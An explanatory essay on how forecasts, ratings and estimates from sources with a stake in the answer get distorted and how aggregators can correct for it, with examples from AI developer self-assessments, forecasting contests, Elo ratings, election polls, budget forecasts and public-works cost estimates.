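# Aggregating forecasts from sources with a stake in the answer, including AI developers' self-assessments

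## How a forecast loses value when its maker wants something besides accuracy

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked sixteen of its own technical staff whether better tooling could, within three months, make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Many yes answers would have pointed to a danger level at which the company's safety policy requires further safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached that level, mainly because of the staff's answers.

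The sixteen may have answered completely honestly, but their employer had an interest in the answer, and anyone who wants to use it has to decide how much that interest matters. The same problem has long existed outside AI. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013), a handbook chapter on the economics of forecasting, gives several examples. A securities analyst who publishes optimistic forecasts about a company may win that company's banking business for his firm. Managers gain when investors think well of their firm's prospects, and politicians in office gain when voters expect good times.

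A forecast is a statement about something its maker cannot yet check, and it is most useful when it includes a number, such as a 70% chance of rain or profits of 100 million next year. A rating puts a thing into a class, as when a bank grades a loan or a developer places a model below a danger level. It is in effect a forecast, because each class implies some expected behaviour, such as how often loans of that grade default. An aggregate is a single forecast made by combining several, usually with a mean, a median or a weighted average. An interested source is a person or body that gains from the content of its forecast, apart from its accuracy. Gains from accuracy don't count because nearly every forecaster has them, so a weather service that keeps its customers by being accurate is not an interested source.

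### The Brier score and a side payment

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her score expects to do best by reporting her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse.

The Brier score is the usual example. Write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the stated probability, and square the difference; the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set it out in this form, as a loss, so that low is good. (Gneiting and Raftery count high scores as good. Most recent work has gone the other way, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and nothing in the argument depends on it.)

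Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance. If she says 0.7, she loses 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, and her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9, she loses 0.01 or 0.81, and her expected loss is 0.25. For any belief p and any report r the sum works out as

expected loss = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty itself and remains even if she is honest. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for shading, which means reporting a figure that differs from one's belief in the direction that benefits the forecaster. She shaded by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04.

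Suppose a forecasting platform pays a forecaster so that each point of Brier loss costs her 1,000 dollars. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 costs her 40 dollars on average. A client can therefore buy the higher number for 50 dollars, even though the scoring rule is still proper.

Because the penalty grows with the square of the shift, it is also very small for small shifts. A shift of 0.05 carries a penalty of 0.0025, a sixteenth of the penalty for a shift of 0.2. If her outside gain rises by k for each unit of probability she reports, her best report is p + k/2, so any such gain gives her a reason to report something other than what she believes. At the platform's prices, a gain of four dollars per percentage point is enough to move her best report from 0.7 to 0.9.

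A forecaster's private gain often arrives all at once, when the forecast crosses a threshold. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a small-town mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if the local weather forecaster puts the chance of rain above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Boutilier defines her net score as her payment for the forecast plus her private benefit from the decision it brings about. A scoring rule that is proper for the payment alone may not be proper for the net score.

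Suppose the mayor pays the kickback only for forecasts above 40%. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 35%, reporting 41% wins the kickback and worsens her expected score by only 0.0036. If she believes it is 5%, the same report worsens her expected score by 0.1296, thirty-six times as much. If she believes it is 60%, she can report truthfully and still collect the kickback. False reports therefore come mostly from forecasters whose beliefs are just below the threshold. This is a problem for safety thresholds, because a ruling on a model matters most when the model is close to the threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where ruling the danger level out was difficult.

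A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score the forecast against. For many ratings, no outcome ever arrives, or it arrives years later, when nobody is checking. Forecasters then face no penalty for shading a rating away from what they believe, so even a small gain is reason enough to do it.

### Truth, honest error and bias

It helps to split a report into parts:

report = truth + honest error + bias

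Bias pushes forecasts in a particular direction, while honest error varies haphazardly from one forecaster to the next. For example, one forecaster may have read a misleading article, and another may have a talkative friend at a supplier.

In a simple example, a company will earn 100 million next year. Each analyst who follows it makes an honest error of about 20 million, up or down, and also adds 10 million because the analyst's bank wants the company as a client. A single analyst's forecast is then 110 million, give or take 20. If the honest errors are independent, averaging n forecasts reduces the typical honest error to 20/√n million but leaves the 10 million bias unchanged. Four analysts therefore give 110 million, give or take 10, and a hundred give 110 million, give or take 2. If b is the bias and σ is the typical honest error of one forecast, the expected squared error of the mean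 is b² + σ²/n. This is 500 for one analyst, 200 for four and 104 for a hundred, and no number of analysts brings it below 100. The average of a hundred forecasts is closer to the truth than most single forecasts, but it is more misleading in one respect, because a reader who forgot about the bias would conclude from the narrow spread that earnings could not be as low as 100 million.

Averaging forecasts at least partly cancels biases that point in different directions, but it leaves the biases that several sources share. Sources in the same trade can share biases because they tend to have the same customers and the same reasons to please them.

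Honest forecasters can also share an error. Marinovic and colleagues consider a shock that comes after the forecasts are made but before the result is known, and makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. On a single question, nobody can tell such bad luck from shared bias. Over many questions, the bias keeps the same direction while the luck varies, so a long record of settled forecasts is better evidence about a source than a large panel on one question.

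Marinovic and colleagues point out that a plain mean gives public information too much weight even when forecasters are honest, because they all build the same information into their figures. Suppose public information suggests growth of 2%, the truth is 4%, and each forecaster has a private indication as reliable as the public one. Each forecasts the midpoint between 2% and her private indication. The mean of thousands of such forecasts would be close to 3%, while the mean of the private indications alone would be close to 4%.

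### Three forms of distortion

The analysts who added 10 million were shading the level. They raised the figure because there was more money in a higher one. A source may also want a low figure, as a company does when it estimates the danger of its own product.

Other forecasters move their figures towards the consensus because they fear looking foolish, or away from it when they are competing for a single prize and would gain little by being right along with everyone else. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, the forecasts that are too high balance those that are too low, so checking the mean error would not reveal this shading. It still reduces the information in the forecasts. If forecasters rely heavily enough on what everyone already knows, adding more of them can make the consensus less informative.

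A source can be selective even if every figure it publishes is honest, because it can withhold a result, leave a test undone or decline to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how scoring forecasters by their average Brier score encourages this. Suppose a forecaster's average is 0.16, which is what an honest person expects on questions with a true chance of 20% or 80%. A question with a true chance of 70% has an expected loss of 0.21 even for someone who knows that chance exactly. Answering it will probably make her average worse, so she does better to skip it, along with any other question whose true chance is between 20% and 80%. If she reports anything between 40% and 60%, her average gets worse whether or not the event happens. Yet the public may most want an informed opinion on such questions. Skipping them is a form of resting,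 which means protecting a rating or record by not competing, not forecasting or not trying.

An AI model's test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. On one task, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic got a best speedup of 190 times with its standard tooling and 427 times with an experimental setup. The company estimates that a speedup of 200 times represents about eight hours of human work and one of 300 times about forty, so the two results fall on opposite sides of the forty-hour mark. Anthropic published both, but a developer that had stopped at its standard tooling would have truthfully reported only the lower result.

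Selection is probably the hardest problem for an aggregator, because there is no false figure to adjust. An aggregator who knows that an analyst always adds 10 million can subtract it, but can't work out from a result of 190 what a test that nobody ran would have found.

### Motive and sincere optimism

A source with a biased record may still be honest. A forecaster may sincerely think too well of her firm's prospects or her product's safety, so that her belief differs from the truth. She may also know better and say otherwise, so that her report differs from her belief. Marinovic and colleagues use "bias" only for this gap between report and belief. An outsider usually sees only the report and, with luck, the outcome, and so measures both kinds of bias together.

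The data seldom show whether forecasters exaggerate to stand out from competitors or because they are overconfident. When Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to three decades of published forecasts of American economic growth, they found that forecasters gave their private information about twice the weight it deserved. Their chapter concedes that both explanations fit this evidence. Comparing named forecasts with anonymous ones might help, since anonymous forecasters should have nobody to impress. But forecasters often seem to submit the same figures to both kinds of survey, and the chapter's own rough comparison was inconclusive.

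Forecasters who shade their forecasts need a different remedy from those who are sincerely too optimistic. A higher reward for accuracy will move a forecaster who shades back towards what she believes, but it will not move a sincere optimist, who already reports her belief. She needs better evidence or a look at her own past misses. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, raises both possibilities about the staff survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It thought the survey's framing might push employees towards answers that made the model look less capable, and it separately doubted that people can judge well how much AI affects their work. Neutral wording would help only with the first problem.

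Stakes also vary in size. In the Anthropic case, a model that reached the danger level would have required the company to meet a security standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The company already met the standard and had chosen to prepare such a report anyway. If the staff had said the model reached that level, the company would therefore have had less additional work to do than the word "safeguards" suggests, though it may have had other things to lose by announcing the result.

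### Four views on what an aggregator should do

People who combine such forecasts disagree about how to handle the problem. Some would keep the interested source, which often knows the most, and correct or down-weight its figures according to the bias in its past record. Others would use forecasters with no stake in the answer and combine their forecasts with a robust average such as the median, which a minority of extreme forecasts can move only a limited amount. A third group would use payments, penalties or outside checks to make honest reporting the source's best option. A fourth group would treat the forecast as strategic and ask what the source would have said if the facts had been different. They would therefore give more weight to a statement that hurts the source's interests than to one that helps them.

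## What different motives do to a forecast

Which of these views suits a case depends partly on what the source wants. An analyst whose bank wants a company's business gains from a high forecast, so his bias has a known direction. Many other forecasters don't care whether the forecast is high or low, but they may want to look well informed, finish first, keep what they know from their rivals or keep a good rating. These motives damage forecasts in different ways.

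### Looking well informed

An economist who sells forecasts wants her clients, who pay for accuracy, to think she has good information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, showed that this often gives her a reason not to report her best forecast, even when clients judge her only by comparing her forecasts with the outcomes.

Suppose that public information points to growth of 2%, while the economist has equally reliable private information, perhaps from talking to manufacturers, that points to 6%. Her best forecast is the midpoint, 4%. If her clients believe that she reports honestly, they can work backwards from 4% to her private figure of 6%. They already had the public information, so they judge her on what she added to it, by comparing the 6% with actual growth at the end of the year.

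The forecaster expects growth of 4%, so she expects her private indication of 6% to look two points too high. She would look better if her clients thought the indication had been 4%, and they will think so if she forecasts 3%. She therefore moves her forecast towards the consensus. Without any public information, her best forecast would equal her private indication, and she would gain nothing by moving it.

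Shading stops working once clients learn to correct for it. When they know that the forecaster says 3% if her evidence indicates 6%, she has to say 2.5% to make them believe 4%. When they have learned that too, she has to say 2.25%. If this went on, everybody would end up forecasting 2%, and the forecasts would be worthless.

Marinovic and colleagues describe a less drastic equilibrium of the model, in which clients believe the economist about whether her indication is above or below the consensus, but not about how far. An economist with an indication of 6% expects growth above 2%, so she wants her clients to think her indication was high. But she would always like them to think it was less extreme than it was, so they have no reason to believe her about the distance. The resulting forecasts are vague, but they no longer lean towards the consensus.

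If an economist moves every forecast halfway to the consensus, an aggregator who knows this can recover her belief by doubling the forecast's distance from the consensus. If she says only "above" or "below", no formula can recover the rest of what she knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a sample of London dustmen had done surprisingly well at forecasting the economy. The dustmen presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect, though this anecdote is not much of a test.

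The argument depends on the economist not knowing how good her own information is. If she does know, she has a reason to exaggerate, because a forecast far from the consensus shows confidence. Marinovic and colleagues report that the incentive to shade towards the consensus outweighs the incentive to exaggerate when public information is vague, and that the reverse can be true when it is precise.

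The evidence is mixed. Several studies in their survey found that less experienced securities analysts stay closer to the consensus, which fits the theory, because young analysts still have a reputation to build. Lamont (2002) found that older and better established economic forecasters make more extreme and less accurate forecasts. But Chen and Jiang (2006) and Bernhardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether analysts in general give their own information too little weight, and both found that they give it too much.

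Honest forecasts lie close together when nobody has much private information, so a narrow spread does not prove herding, though people often take it as proof. Such forecasts are too low in boom years and too high in slumps, because an honest forecaster with weak information stays near the average.

### Competing for first place

In a contest, a forecaster's rank matters more than her accuracy. Suppose the economist competes against a very large number of rivals, and everyone whose forecast turns out exactly right shares the prize. Her chance of being right is highest if she forecasts 4%. Moving slightly further from the consensus barely lowers that chance, while the number of rivals making the same forecast, with whom she would have to share the prize, falls steadily. In the formula that Marinovic and colleagues derive for this case, her private indication gets a weight of 0.62 instead of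 0.5, so she forecasts about 4.5%.

Comparing forecasts with their errors can help detect whether forecasters are trying to win a contest or herding towards the consensus. An honest forecast should not be correlated with its error. If a forecaster's high forecasts tended to be too high, she could improve them by lowering them. Contestants' high forecasts do tend to be too high, and their low ones too low. Forecasters who herd show the opposite pattern. The comparison has to use individual forecasts, because the mean of many honest forecasts shows the same pattern as herding.

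Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. These forecasts show the contest pattern, with a correlation of 0.41 between forecasts and errors. The weight on private information was 0.27, about double the honest weight, and the formula for a pure contest gives 0.32 with the same estimates. The fitted weight of the reputational motive was too small to distinguish from zero.

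The calculation treats the 1,318 forecasts as independent, but they concern only 33 yearly outcomes, so a few surprising years could account for much of the result. The two motives also have opposite effects that can cancel exactly, so a panel that shows no pattern may still contain both.

Contestants who forecast probabilities also exaggerate. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. Only the one with the better score wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which by her own estimate raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225.

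Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied two forecasters who each earn a payment based on a proper scoring rule, plus a bonus for beating the other. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result, forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Real contestants think this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict the games of an American college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, and then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts the organiser, because the forecasts aren't what the contestants believe and because the contestants spend effort on their rivals that they could have spent on the games.

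Exaggeration can make the mean forecast more accurate, because it offsets some of the excess weight that a plain mean gives to public information. In the earlier example, where the truth is 4% and the mean of many honest forecasts is about 3%, the mean of contest forecasts would be about 3.2%. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) proved a result of this kind for a model in which everyone knows how the information arises. Witkowski and colleagues reply that there are methods of combining forecasts that usually beat the plain mean and can use honest reports.

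### A lottery in place of a ranking

An organiser cannot fix such a contest by ranking forecasters differently. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing the winner makes honesty strictly the best choice unless the rule involves chance. A finite number of events has only finitely many combinations of results on which a forecaster might win, but she can submit infinitely many different reports, so some false report must win in exactly the same cases as the true one.

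They therefore use a lottery. Each of n forecasters gets a score between 0 and 1 on an event, namely 1 minus her Brier loss. Her chance of winning the prize is then

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

These chances are never negative and always add up to one. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she can raise her chance of winning only by raising her own expected score, which is highest under a proper scoring rule when she reports her belief. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

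However, the best forecaster often loses under this rule. Her score can exceed the others' average by at most 1, so with n forecasters her chance of winning is at most 2/n. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster wins no more than 2% of the time. Under mild conditions, no other rule that encourages honest reporting does better for two forecasters and one event.

With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the events have to be independent, and the forecasters have to believe that they are, so ten questions about the same war would not work.

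The number of events also has to be large. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters. For example, with 100 events, one perfect forecaster and 99 hopeless ones, the perfect forecaster can expect to win two lotteries and each of the others about one. The luckiest of the 99 will probably win four or more and take the prize.

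If everyone were honest, picking the forecaster with the highest total score would need far fewer events, because doubling the number of forecasters would add only a fixed number of events. Frongillo and colleagues need almost as few by drawing the winner at random from all the forecasters, with chances that rise smoothly with each forecaster's total score. No single report then changes the chances much, and any report far from a forecaster's belief is a worse choice for her whatever the others do. The reports are only approximately honest, but that seems a small drawback given how many events the method saves.

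### When ordinary contests stay roughly honest

Organisers have mostly ignored these proposals. One reason may be a common belief that forecasters do best by being honest anyway if the contest has enough events. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) tested this belief mathematically in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* and found that it is sometimes false.

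In their counterexample, one forecaster is far better than the rest. Suppose there are 32 events, each with a 90% chance of going a particular way. She knows which outcome is likelier, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If she honestly says 90%, she beats them when more than 70% of the events, or at least 23, go the way she expects. If she says 70%, she needs more than 60%, or at least 20. So she moves her forecasts towards her rivals' to protect her lead, and adding more events does not remove this incentive.

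The forecaster gains very little by misreporting, since an honest report would lose fewer than one such contest in a thousand. Even a slight preference for honesty might stop her. But if she does misreport, anyone who uses her forecasts gets 70% for events that she knows have a 90% chance.

Two forecasters of similar ability report more honestly. If each thinks she has a fair chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's score, her chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with her own score. Maximising her expected score then nearly maximises her chance of winning, so she reports close to what she believes. But over very many events, even a small difference in skill decides the contest, and the weaker forecaster again has reason to gamble.

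Monroe and colleagues conjecture that several good forecasters will still exaggerate, because each has to beat the best of the others, but that the ordinary contest usually picks one of the best forecasters anyway. If both conjectures are right, contests are a decent way to find good forecasters but don't reliably show what they think. In their 2025 published version, they note that organisers still rarely use the honest alternatives.

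### Keeping information back

A contestant can also improve her rank by keeping her rivals less informed. Sempere and Lawsen describe how this worked in 2021 on public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, where many people forecast the same questions and can explain their reasoning in comments. A good comment helps everyone who reads it, which reduces its author's lead.

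One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". Eight of the ten commented on fewer than a fifth of the questions they answered, and one on fewer than 1%. These low rates are weak evidence of a motive to withhold information, since writing comments takes time and there is no comparison with a platform that rewards them. The forecaster's own account is better evidence. A tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes eventually required each participant to publish at least three comments.

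Users of Good Judgment Open can see each other's probabilities, so when a forecaster with a good record says 100% and leaves the comment blank, others can guess that she knows something. Forecasters also have reasons to explain their thinking, because readers will often point out flaws in a weak argument. But Sempere and Lawsen worry that forecasters who share their reasoning help their rivals and get nothing back, so over time the leaders may be the ones who share least.

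Besides hiding information, a forecaster whose score depends on the average of the others could open puppet accounts and have them forecast badly. On the betting market PredictIt, people have published fake polls. In July 2017, a group called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. A share that would pay one dollar if Stabenow kept her seat fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and closed the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the main aim was to fool the press, and the pollster denied wanting to move the market. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider false information an urgent problem on forecasting platforms in 2021, though they expected it to grow as prizes did.

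Some scores also reward people who add no information. Suppose a platform subtracts the others' average Brier loss from a forecaster's own and adds up the differences over all questions. Two people have forecast 40% and 80%, and a third knows nothing and copies their mean, 60%. If the event happens, the first two lose 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, and the copier loses 0.16. If it doesn't, they lose an average of 0.40 and she loses 0.36. She beats the average by 0.04 either way. The platform then includes her copy in the crowd's forecast as though it were a separate opinion. When news arrives and she fails to update, her old forecast keeps the crowd's forecast from moving as far as it should.

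### Protecting a rating

A player's rating is a forecast of how they will do in their next match. In the Elo system, used in chess, a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was a surprise. When both ratings are correct, neither player gains or loses points on average. All this assumes that players keep playing and try to win.

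A prize for having a high rating undermines the first assumption. Suppose that a tournament invites everyone with a rating of at least 2,000 on 31 December, and that a player reaches 2,005 in October. A game against an equal opponent would move her rating ten points up or down. She gains nothing from a higher rating, but a loss would put her below 2,000, so she can only be certain of her invitation if she stops playing. A player at 1,995 has every reason to continue. Players therefore tend to stop after a lucky run, and ratings just above 2,000 will on average be too high. The same thing happens when a forecaster with a good average Brier score skips difficult questions, or when an AI developer puts little effort into testing its own model.

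The organiser can require a minimum number of games, but the player may then choose opponents who are unlikely to hurt her. Bodwin and Zhang (2022), in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, analyse this choice. From their definitions it follows that

expected change in rating = K × (true chance of winning − chance that the ratings imply)

where K is the number of points at stake in the game. Take a player with a rating of 2,000 whose true strength is 1,800, and let K be 20. Against an opponent of 1,900, her rating implies that she wins 64% of the time, but she really wins 36%, so she expects to lose 5.6 points a game. Against an opponent of 1,400 the two figures are 97% and 91%, and she expects to lose only 1.2. If she must play, she does better to avoid her equals.

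Many versions of Elo also treat any rating difference above 400 points as 400. Her rating then implies a 91% chance against the opponent rated 1,400, which is also her true chance, so she can play him all year without expecting to lose points. If the true odds keep following the Elo curve, she can expect to gain points from weaker opponents.

Bodwin and Zhang call a rating system opponent indifferent if a player's expected rating change does not depend on whom she plays, provided that the opponent's rating is correct. They proved that such a system cannot rank an endless ladder of players in which each beats the one below with the same probability, above 50%. Under indifference, the players' advantages over 50% must add up. If Ann beats Bob 75% of the time and Bob beats Carl 75% of the time, Ann must beat Carl 100% of the time, and the system cannot include a fourth player whom Carl beats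 75% of the time. Chess has a much longer ladder, from beginners to masters.

Their second theorem is more hopeful because it requires players to be indifferent only among reasonably well-matched opponents. A system achieves this exactly when, within the chosen range, K is constant and the first player's chance of winning equals one half plus a function of her rating minus the same function of her opponent's. A stronger form of the requirement leads to the system that Jeff Sonas proposed for chess in 2002, in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the rating difference, up to 400 points. If each 100 points adds ten percentage points, a player whose rating is 200 points too high wins 20 percentage points less often than predicted. With K at 20, she loses an average of four rating points a game against any opponent in range.

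Sonas found that his straight line fitted games between strong chess players as well as the Elo curve did, but the Elo curve fitted better when he later included weaker players. Closing this loophole may therefore make the ratings less accurate. The theorem covers only the choice of opponent, so it doesn't help with the player who stops in October.

Some players have even raised their ratings by losing on purpose. Pokémon Go used a version of the Glicko-2 rating system, which tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating and changes the rating faster when that uncertainty is high. Players first lost many games, until they met only weak opponents whom they could beat or lose to at will. They then alternated wins and losses, which increased the uncertainty while the rating stayed about the same. After that, a few wins raised the rating far above where it had started. Bodwin and Zhang cite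 a fix proposed by Ebtekar and Liu.

The table sets out what an aggregator could look for in each case.

| Motive | Direction of distortion | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Looking well informed, to readers who take forecasts at face value | Towards the consensus | High forecasts tend to be too low, and low ones too high |
| Looking well informed, to readers who allow for shading | None, but forecasts become vague | Forecasts give a direction and little detail |
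| Winning a contest | Usually away from the consensus; towards it for a clear leader | High forecasts tend to be too high, and low ones too low; a clear leader's probabilities are too cautious |
| Keeping information from rivals | None in the forecaster's own figure; the crowd's forecast misses what she knows | Few comments from top forecasters; confident forecasts without reasons |
| Protecting a rating | Rating stays above true strength | Long breaks after a good run; ratings bunched just above a qualifying line; mostly weak opponents |

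## First view: keep the interested source and correct its bias

Many important US House races get little or no nonpartisan polling, according to Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's election-forecasting site. An aggregator who refuses polls from interested sources often has no polls of those races. Interested sources are well informed in other fields too. A finance ministry sees tax receipts before anyone else, and the engineers who want a railway built usually know the route best.

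People who hold the first view would subtract each source's average past error from its next forecast. They don't need to know whether the source deliberately skewed its forecasts or was sincerely optimistic, because the correction is the same either way.

### How much weight the source deserves

Suppose a company wants to know how long a project will take. The project's manager, who wants funding, says 14 months. Her past forecasts were on average 10 months too short, so the company adds 10 and gets 24. An outside consultant with nothing to gain says 30 months.

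The manager knows the project well, and apart from bias, her forecasts are typically off by 5 months. But her bias varies around its average by about 10 months, because she needs the money more in some years than in others. The consultant has no bias and is typically off by 10 months.

The variance of a forecast is the square of its typical error, and the variances of independent errors add up. After the correction the manager's variance is 5² + 10² = 125, and the consultant's is 10² = 100. If the manager gets a weight of w and the consultant the rest, the variance of the combined forecast is

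125w² + 100(1 − w)²

This is lowest when 125w = 100(1 − w), which makes w equal to 0.44. The same calculation for any number of independent sources gives the general rule:

weight is proportional to 1 / (variance of honest error + variance of bias)

The company's combined forecast is then about 27 months, with a typical error of 7.5 months. The consultant's forecast alone would have a typical error of 10 months, so including the manager's forecast helps even though she is less reliable than the consultant. If the company knew her bias exactly each time, her variance would be 25, her weight would rise to 0.80, and the combined forecast's typical error would fall to 4.5 months.

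The rule doesn't depend on the average size of the bias. Once the company has noticed the bias, a manager who always shades forecasts by 40 months is as useful as an honest one, and much more useful than one who unpredictably shades them by either nothing or 20 months.

Asking more people with the same bias helps little. If nine of the manager's colleagues share her bias and are as well informed as she is, the variance of the ten forecasts' average is 100 + 25/10 = 102.5, compared with 125 for her forecast alone. Using the median instead of the average would not fix this. The typical error of the combined forecast falls only from 7.5 months to 7.1. Adding a second independent consultant instead of the nine colleagues would reduce it to 6.0 months.

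### Polls

Polling firms' results often lean consistently towards one party because of the methods the firms use, and aggregators call this lean a house effect. FiftyPlusOne, another American polling site, puts the largest at six or seven points on the margin between the parties.

To correct for a firm's house effect, Silver Bulletin compares its polls with other firms' polls from the same time and subtracts part of the difference. It subtracts only a small fraction if the firm has polled a question once or twice, because a gap in so few polls may be luck, and nearly all of the difference if the firm polls very frequently. If house effects are typically 2 points and chance typically moves a single poll by 4 points, the best fraction to subtract after n polls is 4/(4 + 16/n), which is 20% after one poll, 50% after four and 90% after 36.

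Silver Bulletin starts by assuming that a party's or campaign's poll of the national vote for Congress shifts the margin about 1.7 points in the sponsor's favour. It gradually replaces this assumption with the polling firm's own record. It also leaves sponsored polls out of the average it uses to measure other pollsters' house effects.

The correction is larger in Silver Bulletin's model of the 2026 congressional and governors' elections, because the polls that campaigns release to the public have historically favoured their own side by about 4 points. FiftyPlusOne first subtracts the polling firm's house effect, then moves a sponsored poll one more point towards the sponsor's opponent and gives it less weight. These figures measure somewhat different things, but the choice of correction can change which candidate leads. A candidate two points ahead in her own campaign's poll is still just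 ahead after a correction of 1.7 points, but two points behind after a correction of 4.

Part of the 4 points probably comes from selection, since a campaign can commission several polls and publish the most favorable one. An average correction covers this too, as long as campaigns keep choosing which polls to publish in the same way.

Aggregators measure house effects against other polls, so correcting for them doesn't remove an error that every firm makes. In 2016, for example, Republicans beat their polls across the board.

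Silver Bulletin treats the race ratings of political newsletters similarly. The newsletters have no obvious stake, but until late in a campaign they tend to rate races as if the two parties were tied nationally. In early August 2026, their ratings implied a Democratic lead of about 2 points, while the model's estimate was about 7. The model therefore shifts every rating 5 points towards the Democrats and gives the result about a sixth of the weight in congressional races that have polls. This corrects the newsletters' error about the national margin while keeping their good information about which races are closer than others.

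### Budget forecasts

A government that expects growth to close its deficit can put off raising taxes or cutting spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The average errors were all optimistic, and they were larger for forecasts further ahead.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by (% of GDP) | Growth too high by (percentage points) |
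|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

American and British forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too high by about 3% of GDP. That roughly equalled the two countries' average deficits, so their governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

Subtracting these averages from the next official forecast would improve it only modestly. Individual three-year budget errors scatter by about 3% of GDP around their average, so subtracting 1.5% removes less than a fifth of the mean squared error. A better correction would account for the state of the economy. For each percentage point by which GDP was above its trend, the three-year budget forecast was too high by roughly another 0.3% of GDP.

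The direction of the bias also differs between countries. Budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because the government had set a balanced-budget target and didn't want to miss it. Correcting the later forecasts for the earlier bias would have moved them in the wrong direction.

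It is hard to say how much of the optimism is deliberate. Frankel mentions that officials who write a budget may publish an ambitious spending target that they know they will miss, to get as close to it as they can.

His favourite exception is Chile, whose official forecasts were not overoptimistic even in booms. In 2000 the country assigned independent expert panels to estimate trend output and the long-run price of copper, which determine how much of a deficit counts as temporary. The government ran surpluses in the boom of 2002 to 2007 and could afford to spend more in the recession that followed. This goes further than correcting the ministry's forecast, because outsiders supply the two numbers that a government would most like to choose.

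However, the Chilean evidence is weaker than it looks. Frankel's series of one-year budget forecasts for Chile runs from 1977 to 2009. Most of it predates the panels, so they can't fully explain its good average.

### Cost estimates for public works

Transport planners underestimate costs so regularly that governments have adopted official corrections. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and final costs for 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. They thought honest error was a poor explanation, since honest planners should have overestimated about as often and should have learned from decades of overruns. Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) then gave the British Department for Transport guidance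 on raising such estimates.

The *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* from HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, gives percentages to add to the estimated cost of a public project. A planner starts with 24% for an ordinary building, 66% for unusual civil engineering such as an innovative railway, and 200% for equipment and software. These are average past overruns for projects at the outline stage. The planner may reduce the percentage as she deals with the usual causes of overruns, but somebody independent has to verify that she has done so.

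For example, planners of a specialist hospital estimated to cost £100 million first add 51%, making £151 million. Choosing an experienced contractor and a proven design, along with a few other precautions, cuts the addition by about a quarter, which lowers the total to £139 million. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires some general addition even when planners have identified a project's risks well.

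HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires the adjustment. Departments should base it on the average error of their own past forecasts and use the generic percentages only if they have no such record. Those percentages come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultants Mott MacDonald. A worked example in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still uses one of them, adding 66% to a £100 million project.

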